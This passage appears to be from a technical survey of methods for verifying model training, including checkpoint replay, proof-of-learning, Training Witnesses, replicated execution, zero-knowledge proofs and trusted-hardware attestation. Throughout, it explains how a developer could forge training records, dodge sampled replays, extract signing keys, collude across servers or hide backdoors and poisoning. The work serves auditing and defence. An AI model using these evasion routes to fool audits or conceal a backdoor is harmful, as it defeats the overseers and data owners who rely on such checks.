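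Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a rule that depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. Neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The argument holds only if the defender can get representative examples of the trigger, which may be difficult in practice. It also does not cover training inputs that an attacker has designed around a secret key. Still, it suggests that checking only the data would miss one of the places where a backdoor is easiest to hide.

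Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure the random numbers. The verifier can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one is honest. Publishing the numbers after training is not enough, because numbers with a backdoor look random.

The two-server method of Duddu and colleagues does none of these. The hospital supplies the model's starting weights, divided into shares like the records, and the servers train from whatever they receive. The hospital could plant a pattern in these weights or submit weights it had already trained on a different, mostly male dataset. If it then chose settings that changed the weights very little, the final model would still reflect the old data, even though the servers had correctly trained it on a balanced set. The servers could prevent this by drawing the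 starting weights themselves.

That remedy is not available for models that deliberately start from an already trained network. The X-ray model in the experiments uses a network that somebody else trained to extract image features, and only the layers added on top are trained on the hospital's records. Drawing those layers' starting weights at random would protect only those layers. The verifier would need separate evidence of how the earlier network was trained.

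Securing the random numbers also works best when the customer specifies the training algorithm and only rents the computers to run it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a customer who relies on the company's expertise is in a much harder position, because the company also chooses the algorithm.

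## Replaying a recorded training run

A verifier who cannot judge the training data from the finished model can replay the training from one checkpoint to the next, as proof-of-training does to establish ownership of a model. She needs the developer's record of the checkpoints, the order of the data, and the settings, including the random seed. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so she replays only a random sample of steps.

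### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose *k* steps in the record are false and the verifier replays each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a replay always exposes a false step, the chance that all of them escape is

$$(1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Chance that all escape if she replays 1% | Chance that all escape if she replays 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
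| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically none |

Replay is therefore good at catching a developer who mixes a large forbidden dataset into the whole run, but poor at catching one who adds a single article. If the article affected ten steps, the verifier would have to replay about 26% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those steps.

Checkpoint spacing also matters. If the developer saves its weights only every 1,000 steps, the verifier has to replay whole segments of 1,000 steps. *k* then becomes the number of false segments, so a hundred false steps inside one segment count as one false segment.

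The verifier must choose which steps to replay after the developer has fixed the record, and be able to tell a false step from hardware noise. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes the usual tolerance, which is larger than ordinary replay error but much smaller than the distance between two runs with different random choices. Even a sensible tolerance leaves some room for cheating. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the distance reduces a great many weights to a single number, so several different checkpoints may pass.

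### Proof-of-learning and its forgers

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed such records to settle who owns a model and to check outsourced training. They assumed that a cheater wants to save computation, and argued that working backwards from stolen weights to a plausible record takes at least as much computation as training the model.

According to Choi and colleagues, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a forger could also choose supposedly random initial weights that were close to the stolen ones, or add noise to training examples so that each step moved the weights in the desired direction.

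Claims about training data need a stricter standard, because a developer with a forbidden dataset to hide may be willing to spend more on a false log than it spent on training. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a forgery that replaces some records in the log with others that produce almost the same change in the weights. A developer who trained on a novel might present a log that lists other texts in its place, and a replay would appear to confirm the log.

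### Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's transcript

Choi and colleagues set out to resist any forger with realistic computing power. In their method, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. To stop the developer from choosing convenient initial weights or rearranging the data, they calculate the random seed from the data itself:

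$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big)$$

Here the *d*'s are the training records, H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings end to end, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer picks to allow more than one experiment. Public procedures turn *s* into the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one record produces a completely different order, so a developer who later swaps the novel for other texts would have to report an order that does not match its checkpoints. The developer also cannot tailor examples to steer the weights, because it must fix the examples before it knows the weights. The rule also makes it harder to hide a backdoor in the initial weights, since the developer can only try different values of *r*.

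The verifier then uses a test based on memorisation, which is much faster than replaying. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. For a record *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

The score rises just after the model trains on the record and then gradually falls. If the transcript is true, records from each segment should therefore have their highest average score at the checkpoint right after that segment. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in 18 segments. They also found it in public models with up to a billion weights. The pattern was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training.

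The verifier needs only about 1% of the records in each segment. She measures their loss at two checkpoints and compares it with the loss on samples of the same size from other training text and from held-out text. The number of evaluations is therefore about 4% of the number of training examples. One evaluation takes about a third as much computing as training on the same example, so the tests add about 1.3% to the computing used for training, not counting replays.

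The researchers tried four kinds of cheating:

| What the developer does | How the verifier can notice |
|---|---|
| Joins checkpoints from two different runs | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Fills in the jump with averages of two checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no fresh memory of the data declared for them |
| Skips part of the declared data | Too many of the segment's records lack the usual rise in memorisation |
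| Trains on extra, undeclared data | The weights move unusually far, and a replay ends somewhere else |

The memorisation test did not help with undeclared data, because the verifier did not know which text to test. In the experiments, the developer added undeclared data to one segment, increasing its data by 50% with similar web text or by 5% with computer code. The unusually large change in the weights showed which segment to replay. But if the developer adds data to every segment, no segment stands out, and the verifier has to replay segments at random. The developer can also keep the change in the weights normal by skipping some declared data to make room for the extra, although the test for skipped data may then identify the segment.

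Choi and colleagues say their method misses modest data additions in a few segments, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It may also miss small direct edits to the weights, or a developer who secretly lowers the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to disguise a large change. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains, because the developer cannot hash that data in advance.

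The method offers little confidentiality. The verifier receives the data, weights and code, and the researchers assume that she will keep them secure. They suggest that the developer could give her hashes and supply the readable files only on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. A Merkle tree would let the developer reveal only the records she samples, but replaying even one of the 18 GPT-2 segments takes about 490 million tokens, as much text as several thousand novels. She could ask the developer to rerun the segment and save checkpoints more often, then repeat the request until the piece left for her to check is small, which would also reduce how much of the data she sees.

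### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma try to avoid showing the verifier any data by moving the replay to the developer's own computers. Their system, Training Witnesses, runs a checking program alongside the training. At every step, it works as follows:

1. Before the update, the program records a short summary of the weights (a sketch), a hash of the optimiser's state and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records a new sketch and a new hash of the optimiser's state.
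3. It calculates a random-looking number from these entries and the earlier record. In about 1% of steps, this number triggers a replay.
4. For a replay, it restores the earlier state, reruns the declared update and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one by a hash and retires the signing key.

The verifier receives the resulting record, which the researchers call a tape. She checks that the signatures are valid, that each step begins where the last one ended, and that the program replayed the steps it should have. She also calculates the sketch of the finished model and looks for it on the tape.

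The developer learns which steps the program will replay only after committing to the results, so it cannot behave honestly on those steps alone. The replay also runs on the same hardware moments later, which should leave less noise for a forger to exploit. But the developer could abandon an unlucky run and start again. If 100 steps were false and each step had a 1% chance of being replayed, the developer would need fewer than three attempts on average to get a run in which no false step was replayed. The verifier therefore has to register each run in advance and count an abandoned one as a failure.

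The sketch summarises the weights at every step, so the program does not have to save them all. To compute it, the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table **Q** with far fewer columns. A change **δ** to a row of weights leaves the sketch unchanged only if **δQ** = 0. If **Q** has *l* columns, such a change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row, so a developer cannot hide an edit to *l* or fewer weights in a row.

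The mathematical guarantee is weaker for some changes to the weights. A replay compares the sketch and the whole optimiser state, but only one individual weight, chosen at random. If a developer alters 100 of a model's two billion weights in a way that the sketch misses, and leaves the optimiser state alone, the proof guarantees only a 0.01 × 100 / 2,000,000,000 chance of detection, or one in two billion. Training on different data would normally change the optimiser state as well, and then the (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> formula applies.

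The experiments give better grounds for trusting the sketch. Liu and Sharma tried to change how a model with 100 million weights behaved on chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same. The sketch detected every altered model they plotted, and the more closely they tried to match the original sketch, the less they could change the behaviour.

The overhead tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, trained on two linked graphics processors, the system increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The processors spent much of this training exchanging data, so the system could do some of its work while they waited. In a small test, training loss was exactly the same with and without the system. The overhead is low enough for academic work, but the largest commercial models are far bigger than any tested.

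### What the tape reveals

A replay itself reveals almost nothing to the verifier. The program reads the data and weights on the developer's machine, and the tape includes only the number of the replayed step and the declared and recalculated values of one weight. The developer can also keep its training procedure private, because the tape contains a hash of the update program, not the program itself.

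The batch hashes are a bigger risk. To let outsiders search for a passage, the program hashes every run of *L* consecutive tokens in the training data. If *t* stands for a token's number in the vocabulary, the hash of the window that starts at position *r* is

$$H_r = t_r a^{L-1} + t_{r+1} a^{L-2} + \dots + t_{r+L-1} \pmod{P}$$

where *a* is a fixed number and *P* a large prime. This rolling hash is quick to compute because neighbouring windows overlap, but the overlap also gives away information. Multiplying one hash by *a* and subtracting the result from the next cancels every token that the windows share:

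$$H_{r+1} - aH_r \equiv t_{r+L} - a^L t_r \pmod{P}$$

Only two unknown tokens remain. The experiments use a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, so there are about ten billion possible pairs. If *P* is much larger than that, usually only one pair fits, and a computer can find it by trying each value for one token and calculating the other. Anyone who has the hashes in order and knows *a* and *P* could therefore recover the training text.

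This follows from the formula in the paper. An implementation could prevent it by applying an ordinary hash to each value before publication, though outsiders could still test guesses, as they can with any unsalted hash. Liu and Sharma also mention an option to store the model's most likely predictions for every training input, which would reveal even more.

The system's uses are also narrower than the word "privacy-preserving" suggests. The paper distinguishes three settings:

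- Open training: the developer publishes the data, procedure and weights. The researchers claim protection against both undeclared use of a record and false claims to have withheld one.
- Open weights: the developer publishes the weights but hides the training data. They claim protection only against undeclared use, such as training on test questions.
- API access: customers can only send queries to the model. The system certifies nothing, because the verifier needs the weights to calculate the sketch.

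The fuller protection is available only where the training data is already public. A company that keeps its chatbot's weights secret would have to give a verifier those weights, the initial weights and the optimiser state before she could check the recording.

The verifier also has to trust the checking program, which runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand or alter. They assume the developer cannot forge its behaviour, copy its code for other uses or modify it without invalidating the tape. A developer who extracted the signing keys could sign an entirely invented record.

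The proofs assume a cryptographically secure link to the program, such as a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly. For speed, the paper uses the obfuscated version instead, so the low overhead applies to a version that doesn't meet the proofs' assumption. The program also shares some of its working environment with the developer's code, and the paper describes its protection there as "best-effort".

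Liu and Sharma asked an agent running the language model Kimi K3 to produce a false but valid tape, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. The agent's failure is weak evidence that a developer with a team of engineers and months to work would also fail. Obfuscation may be enough for the public research leaderboard that Liu and Sharma built, where the reward for cheating is modest, but a company facing a large copyright claim has a much stronger motive to break it.

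### Why undeclared data is harder to rule out

A developer can prove that it used a record with one genuine training step, but to prove that it used no undeclared data, it must account for everything that shaped the weights. A verifier cannot test for an undeclared record unless she already suspects that particular record, because it is not in the transcript.

Replaying a training step can reveal undeclared data even if nobody knows what the data contained, because an extra batch changes the step's result. Liu and Sharma inserted undeclared text throughout training and replayed 1% of the steps. They report that this almost always detected the amounts of text that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But a publisher may care about one article, which could have affected only one step, and replaying 1% of the steps would probably miss it.

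Data can also enter outside the recorded steps. A developer could start with weights it had already trained on forbidden text. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the initial weights and assume she would notice any large amount of undeclared information in them. That assumption is reasonable when the weights are freshly drawn random numbers, but doubtful when the developer is fine-tuning an existing model. A developer could also store a dataset inside the training code, so the system measures the size of the compiled program to limit how much data it could hold.

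Even a complete and accurate tape would not rule out indirect use. If one model learns from a novel and then writes stories that are used to train another, the second model's tape may show no passage from the novel. Whether the developer "used" the novel is then partly a legal question, which replaying the second run cannot settle.

### Repeating the training on several servers

A data owner who rents computers for training may worry instead that the company running them will plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending parts of the training to several cloud companies and comparing the models they return, so the owner does not need to replay anything herself. Honest servers should return models that behave alike, while a backdoored model should differ from those and, if the attackers act separately,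 from other backdoored models.

The experiments covered 15 training runs, each on 16 servers, half of which planted backdoors. The method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server. It compares the models' behaviour because an attacker could evade a comparison of weights by taking smaller training steps. The preferred measure works for models that sort inputs into categories, but not for those that generate text.

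Repeating more of the training improves detection but costs more. If a server needs only one altered step to plant a backdoor, the chance of repeating that step is

$$\frac{m \times k}{T}$$

where *m* is the number of segments that the owner repeats, *k* is now the number of steps in each segment and *T* is the total number of steps. In one of their examples, the run has 45 segments of 2,000 steps. Repeating five of them on 16 servers would give an 11% chance of covering the altered step, but would require about 1.7 times as much computing as the original run, on top of that run. The owner can use fewer servers, but the standard test needs about six honest ones to work well.

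The method also assumes that the companies do not collude. In a test where a third of the returned models contained the same backdoor, the method still identified the culprit. But Jia and colleagues warn that it could make many mistakes if colluding servers match or outnumber honest ones.

The larger problem for confidential data is that every server has to read the records it trains on. In the main image experiments, each repeated segment goes through the dataset about five times, so every server reads every image. A hospital that used 16 cloud companies would gain evidence that none had tampered with its model, but it would have to trust all 16 with its patients' X-rays.

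## Zero-knowledge proofs about training

Replaying a training run usually requires somebody outside the developer's company to read the data. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, a hospital can keep its X-rays and weights on its own computers and publish only commitments and a proof. The proof covers every step, so it can catch a single step on undeclared data, which a replay of 1% of the steps would probably miss. But proving a run takes far more computing than training. In one of the first practical systems, a second of ordinary training took about 70 minutes to prove.

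### One training step as arithmetic

Suppose a model estimates a child's age by multiplying the length of a finger bone by a single weight, *w*, which is currently 1.55. The next training record gives a bone length *x* of 2.5 centimetres and an age *y* of 3. The model's estimate is 3.875 years, which is too high, so training lowers the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

$$w' = w - 0.1 \times x\,(wx - y) = 1.55 - 0.1 \times 2.5 \times 0.875 = 1.33125$$

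Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the hospital multiplies every value by 100. The product of two such values is 100 times too large, so the hospital divides it by 100 and drops the remainder. The update then becomes five equations, called constraints:

| Quantity | Constraint | With the hospital's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate *p* | *wx* = 100*p* + *r*₁ | 155 × 250 = 100 × 387 + 50 |
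| Error *e* | *e* = *p* − *y* | 87 = 387 − 300 |
| Gradient *g* | *xe* = 100*g* + *r*₂ | 250 × 87 = 100 × 217 + 50 |
| Change *s* | 10*g* = 100*s* + *r*₃ | 10 × 217 = 100 × 21 + 70 |
| New weight *w*′ | *w*′ = *w* − *s* | 134 = 155 − 21 |

Because of the rounding, the new weight is 1.34 instead of 1.33125. The learning rate is public, but the hospital commits to all the other numbers and proves in zero knowledge that they satisfy the constraints. The verifier learns that the hospital updated the weight correctly, but doesn't learn the weight, the bone length or the age.

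The hospital must also prove that each remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise it could claim an estimate of 300 with a remainder of 8,750, which also satisfies the first equation.

A cheating hospital could also exploit the way numbers in the proof system return to zero when they reach a fixed value. Suppose that value is 101, and the hospital has to divide 7 by 2. The correct answer is 3 with a remainder of 1. But 54 with a remainder of 0 also passes the check, because 54 × 2 is 108, which the system treats as 7. Melissaris and colleagues prevent this by limiting the size of the answer as well as the remainder. In this example, the answer could be at most 50.

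### Checking many equations at once

Training a real model involves too many constraints for the verifier to check one by one. Many contain long sums, because a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Proof systems often check such sums with a method called sumcheck.

Suppose the hospital holds four secret numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that their total is 17. It commits to the formula

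$$T(a, b) = 3 - a + 2b + 3ab$$

which gives the four numbers when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. The check takes three steps:

1. The hospital adds *T*(*a*, 0) to *T*(*a*, 1) and sends the result, 8 + *a*. The verifier tries *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 10, for which the first formula gives 18. The hospital sends *T*(10, *b*), which is 32*b* − 7. The verifier tries *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, gets −7 and 25, and confirms that they add up to 18.
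3. The verifier picks a random value for *b*, say 4, for which the second formula gives 121. The hospital proves that the formula it committed to also gives 121 at *a* = 10 and *b* = 4.

To claim a total of 18, the hospital would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula and the correct one would almost certainly give different values at a random *a*. The hospital would then have to send another wrong formula in the second step, and checking its commitment in the third step would reveal the error. Real systems choose *a* and *b* from an enormous range, so it is practically impossible for a false total to pass. A list of a million numbers needs only about 20 rounds. In the example, 8 + *a* reveals two subtotals, so a zero-knowledge version also disguises each message with random numbers.

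### Linking the steps

Each step must start from the weights that the previous step produced, and the verifier can check this by comparing commitments. The hospital also has to prove that each batch came from the committed dataset, in the agreed order. As with a replay, the initial weights must be public or be generated from an agreed random seed.

If the hospital made a separate proof for each of 10,000 steps, the verifier would have to check 10,000 proofs. In a recursive system, each new proof also shows that the previous one was valid, so the verifier needs to check only the last. Folding merges the constraints for two steps by adding a random multiple of the second set to the first. The merged constraints almost certainly fail if either original set was not satisfied. Both techniques save work for the verifier, but the hospital still has to process every training step.

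### Where the cost comes from

Garg, Policharla and colleagues measured the cost for logistic regression, a simple model that answers a yes-or-no question by giving each input a weight. For a batch of *B* records, the update is

$$w_j = w_{j-1} - \frac{a}{B}\, X_j^{\top}\big(f(X_j w_{j-1}) - y_j\big)$$

where *X* is the table of inputs, *y* the list of correct answers, *a* the learning rate and *f* a function that turns the weighted total into a number between 0 and 1. This is the same calculation as in the bone example, with more weights and the added function *f*.

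The experiment used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes of data. Ordinary training took about one second. It took about 11.5 seconds with the 128-bit whole numbers that the proof requires, without any proving or the function *f*. Proving the training took another 518 seconds, and checking that the hidden data was consistent throughout the proof took 3,690 seconds. Together, these two stages took about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training.

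The verifier needed only about 27 seconds. The researchers estimate that the whole proof is under 350 megabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the data. The times exclude a preparatory stage, which the researchers did not implement and which a developer could run before it has any data. They also cover only one pass through the records, and developers often make several. But a developer can reuse the data checks when it trains another model on the same dataset or proves a statistic about it.

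Rounding adds computation because it follows every multiplication and needs its own proof. Functions such as *f* also take a lot of computation to prove, since they involve more than addition and multiplication. Garg and colleagues replaced the usual curve with three straight lines. For an input of 1, the curve gives 0.73 and the replacement gives 1. They cite earlier work in which such changes hardly affected accuracy, but the developer has to use the simplified function in training too, or the proof will be about a different model.

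An alternative is to publish a table of the function's inputs and outputs and prove that each hidden pair appears in it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such tables for language models. The softmax function, which turns scores into proportions, still accounted for 56–64% of the proving time.

Memory can also be an obstacle, because many proof systems have to keep the record of the whole calculation in memory at once. According to Garg and colleagues, an earlier attempt to prove the training of a simpler model ran out of memory with 2,000 records on a machine with 64 gigabytes.

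Their own system avoids this by having the hospital simulate 512 servers that each compute on shares of the records. The hospital commits to what every server does, and the verifier then inspects a random selection of them, too few to reconstruct any data. Rounding is quick in this arrangement, and using sumcheck for the long multiplications keeps the proof short.

### Deep networks and decision trees

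Proofs for deep networks take much longer. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. ZkAudit, from the same year, takes about five and a half minutes per step for a network with 3.5 million weights.

ZKBoost, Melissaris and colleagues' system for XGBoost, saves time by checking the finished model instead of repeating its training. XGBoost builds a decision tree from the top, and at each branch it chooses the question that best divides the records. Repeating this inside a proof would mean sorting hidden records into branches without revealing where each one went. ZKBoost follows every record to the end of its path in the finished tree, adds up the results from the bottom, and checks that no other question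 would have divided the records better. It can check the trees in parallel because the finished model already contains all of them.

| System | Model | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | About 70 minutes for one pass, plus preparation | About 27 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | About 15 minutes per step | 0.13 seconds |
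| ZkAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | About 5.5 minutes per step | 0.006 seconds |
| ZKBoost | 100 decision trees | 19–53 minutes in total | Verifier takes part throughout |

All four hide the records and the finished model, though the verifier generally knows the training method and its main settings.

The ZKBoost times were measured on a fast local network with a single processor thread. The shortest was for 569 breast cancer records and the longest for tens of thousands of forest records. The time grew in proportion to the number of trees in the model but depended much less on the number of records. On a slower, long-distance connection, the proofs took between 32 and 93 minutes.

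The hospital and the verifier also had to exchange between 52 and 154 gigabytes, even though the breast cancer records would fit in a small spreadsheet. Because ZKBoost is interactive, a regulator who has checked a model cannot pass the proof on to a customer. Melissaris and colleagues suggest replacing the interactive part with a proof that anyone can check, but they expect proving to take longer.

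### Auditing a model trained on hidden data

The systems above are designed for a developer who can read all of its training data. If several banks train a credit model together using secure multi-party computation, no single bank can read all the data, so none can produce such a proof alone. Arc, an auditing system by Lycklama and colleagues, addresses this case.

After training, Arc produces a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to the data each bank supplied. When a client applies for a loan, Arc adds the application and the model's answer to the receipt, which the client keeps. If the bank refuses the loan, the client can request an audit, perhaps to find out which training records influenced the decision or whether the answer would have been different for a man. The computers that run the audit first use the receipt to check that the data, model and application are the original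 ones.

This prevents a bank from removing embarrassing records before the audit. The banks also don't have to keep the training computers running in case somebody complains. Lycklama and colleagues report that their method of checking the inputs is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches and produces evidence up to a million times smaller. These figures cover only the input check, not the entire audit.

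Arc does not give the client a proof of every training step, so she has to trust that at least one of the computers that trained the model was honest, or most of them in some versions. A client who thinks all the banks are colluding would need a proof of training instead.

### ZKPROV and certified datasets

Some systems avoid most of the cost by leaving the training out of the proof. One is *ZKPROV*, the system for linking a language model to a dataset that an authority has signed. The signature covers a description of the dataset, including a hash that fixes its contents. The developer fine-tunes a public or private base model and calculates the difference between the new weights and the old ones, ΔW. It then proves four things:

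- The authority signed the description.
- ΔW is the difference between the two committed sets of weights.
- The developer correctly multiplied ΔW by a list of random-looking numbers, *v*, and added up the results.
- A hash links the description to the user's question and the model's answer.

None of these statements is about what happened during training. Suppose a developer has a certified set of cancer records but fine-tunes the model on posts from a health forum. If two of the weights change by 0.3 and −0.2, and the corresponding values of *v* are 4 and 5, the third statement is that 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.2, which is true whatever data changed the weights. The developer could also prove the other three statements honestly.

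*ZKPROV* claims that a valid proof shows that the certified data influenced the model. But its formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs that use a description the authority never signed, and a developer who has the signed description doesn't need to forge one. The proof also doesn't show that the model produced the answer, because anyone can hash a question and an answer together. The paper suggests combining its method with Kaizen and a proof of the model's output, and those additions would have to provide most of the evidence.

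The reported speed is hard to interpret too. One table gives proving times of 0.84, 1.13 and 1.45 seconds for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, and another gives the same times for one, two and three datasets. A third table gives 122 seconds.

### zkLLMPoT and scores on chosen text

zkLLMPoT proves only how well a finished model scores on a text, although Liang and colleagues describe it as a proof of training. The auditor first chooses a scoring method, such as how badly the model predicts each next word, and the range of scores she will accept. The developer then commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer cannot train the model specially for it. The developer runs the model on that text and proves the score without revealing the weights.

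The proof covers one run of the model, however many steps it took to train. Reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and verification takes under half a second. The commitment to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer can reuse it for later audits. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

These times are for 512 tokens of text. The researchers measured each model's main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. They also call their system, zkLLMPoT, more efficient than Kaizen, but only Kaizen proves a training step.

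A good score on medical text could come from training on a hospital's records or on medical textbooks. The researchers suggest treating an unusually good score on a particular text as a sign that the model was trained on it. This is membership inference, and its error rate for large commercial models is unknown. The proof makes the score reliable but doesn't establish whether the model was trained on the text.

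A random canary would solve this problem. An author who had hidden one of 1,000 random strings in her web page could ask for proven scores on all 1,000 and check whether hers ranked first. The developer would have committed to the weights before seeing the list, and the weights would stay secret. At 50 seconds per string, the proofs would take about 14 hours, though strings much shorter than 512 tokens should take less time.

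The systems therefore support very different claims:

| System | Origin and procedure | Inclusion, exclusion and distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, Kaizen, ZkAudit, ZKBoost | Yes, if the proof covers the whole run and the starting point | Yes, with a further proof about the same committed dataset |
| Arc, with training on hidden data | Yes, if enough of the computers are honest | Yes, through an audit, on the same condition |
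| ZKPROV | No | No |
| zkLLMPoT | No | Inclusion only, as statistical evidence from a canary |

Even where the entry in the table is "yes", the evidence covers only the committed records, which may be false or contain a paraphrase of the text the developer claims to have excluded.

### Language models and network observation

Researchers have also proved training steps for language models, but only in fine-tuning. VeriLoRA proves steps of LoRA, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small number of additional ones. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a hospital that fine-tuned a model for 1,000 steps would need about three days to prove them all. The proof would not show what data was used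 to train the frozen weights.

For the much larger task of training a leading model from scratch, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only randomly chosen parts of the run and using an outside record of network traffic to make the rest hard to fake. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of its private training specification and the Merkle roots of its dataset and initial weights.
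2. At every step, the developer's computers hash six intermediate results from each layer and publish the roots.
3. A device installed by the auditor on the network cables hashes the messages that the computers send each other.
4. After the developer can no longer change these records, the auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats each one on its own hardware and proves that the results match the published hashes and the network traffic.

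The proof checks the floating-point arithmetic that the graphics processors performed, so the developer does not have to train with whole numbers. But a repeated step must match the original to the last bit, which requires removing the small variations that the hardware normally introduces. Removing them slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers expect the hashing to add 0.5% to 1.5%, although their trial version added more. They estimate the total overhead at about 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a run that costs $100 million.

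They describe this as about five orders of magnitude below the usual estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The comparison overstates the saving, because the lower figure excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Much of the saving also comes from proving only some of the training steps, so the design, like a replay, would probably miss forbidden data that the developer used in only a few steps. Within each chosen step, the proof also checks only a sample of the calculations.

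Training on many machines produces traffic between them, so the network device helps to expose work that the developer left out of its records. It cannot detect messages between processors inside the same machine. The device also puts confidentiality at risk, because the traffic can include parts of the weights and gradients. The design requires it to keep only hashes, but a device that secretly kept copies could reveal a lot about the model and perhaps some of the training data. The developer would therefore have to be able to inspect the device, which the auditor must also be able to trust.

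The researchers estimate that a working demonstration is about 36 months away and list 13 open problems. One of the hardest is predicting exactly how a calculation will appear as messages on the network. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The researchers argue that it can be extended to cover both, but so far they have measured only some of its components and have not tested the whole system on a training run.

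## Attestation by trusted hardware

Proving a training run in zero knowledge can take thousands of times as long as the training itself. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), a developer can train at close to normal speed with ordinary software, and the processor signs a statement of what it ran. The verifier gets evidence about the whole run without seeing any data, but she has to trust the hardware, which is often in the developer's own building.

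### How a TEE isolates and signs

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read the memory of every program. On a rented machine, the hypervisor (the software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one server) can read it too. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and blocks other software, including the operating system and hypervisor, from reading or changing that memory. The machine's owner can still switch the program off.

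Intel makes two kinds of TEE, SGX and TDX. SGX protects a single program in an area called an enclave. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, called a trust domain, so developers can run their usual operating system and tools inside it. AMD and Arm offer technologies similar to TDX.

When a hypervisor creates a trust domain, Intel's TDX module hashes the software image loaded into it. The running program can later add data, such as the hash of a dataset. The processor protects all of this with a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the chip's secret key. A separate enclave checks the authentication code and signs the contents with a key that Intel has certified. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* suggests thinking of the result as a certificate that something came from software with a certain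 hash.

Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU), which lies outside the trust domain. To address this, NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode in which it signs a statement of its firmware and settings and exchanges only encrypted messages with the trust domain.

### From encrypted X-rays to a signed report

Suppose a hospital rents a machine from a cloud company and wants to prove to a regulator that half of its X-rays show women. With PAL\*M, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, this could work as follows:

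1. The cloud company starts a trust domain from a software image that the regulator has examined, and the TDX module hashes the image.
2. The hospital uploads its X-rays in encrypted form. It requests a report, checks that the trust domain contains the right software, and then sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the trust domain.
3. The hospital asks the program for the share of women and supplies a challenge.
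4. The program decrypts the records, hashes them and counts the women.
5. It adds the name of the operation, the challenge, and the hashes of the dataset and the result to the report, which the hardware then signs.
6. The regulator checks the signature and the challenge, compares the software and any GPU with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and confirms that the hash of the result matches the share the hospital stated.

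The encryption is an addition to PAL\*M's published protocol, in which the host saves the inputs to disk. A hospital that trusts the host could leave out the encryption.

Because a verifier may check the report long after the calculation, the challenge should be based on a timestamp instead of an unpredictable number.

A TEE can run any program, which makes it more flexible than most cryptographic methods. For example, a publisher who suspects paraphrasing could ask for a search that also finds reworded text.

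### Laminator

*Laminator*, the earlier system for attesting model cards, ran inside SGX enclaves. It could attest the distribution of an attribute in a dataset, the training of a model, its score on a test set, and its answer to a single query. Asokan reports that it added at most 2.05% to the time for dataset statistics and at most 0.32% to training time.

The models were small classifiers for census records, face photographs, and text, and they ran without a GPU. Large language models would be far too slow under those conditions, so the same research group built PAL\*M on TDX and the H100.

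### What a PAL\*M report establishes

PAL\*M defines each claim as a relationship between the inputs and outputs of an operation. For a dataset statistic and for training, the definitions are

$$A = \text{Dist}(D), \qquad M = \text{Train}(D, T, R, K)$$

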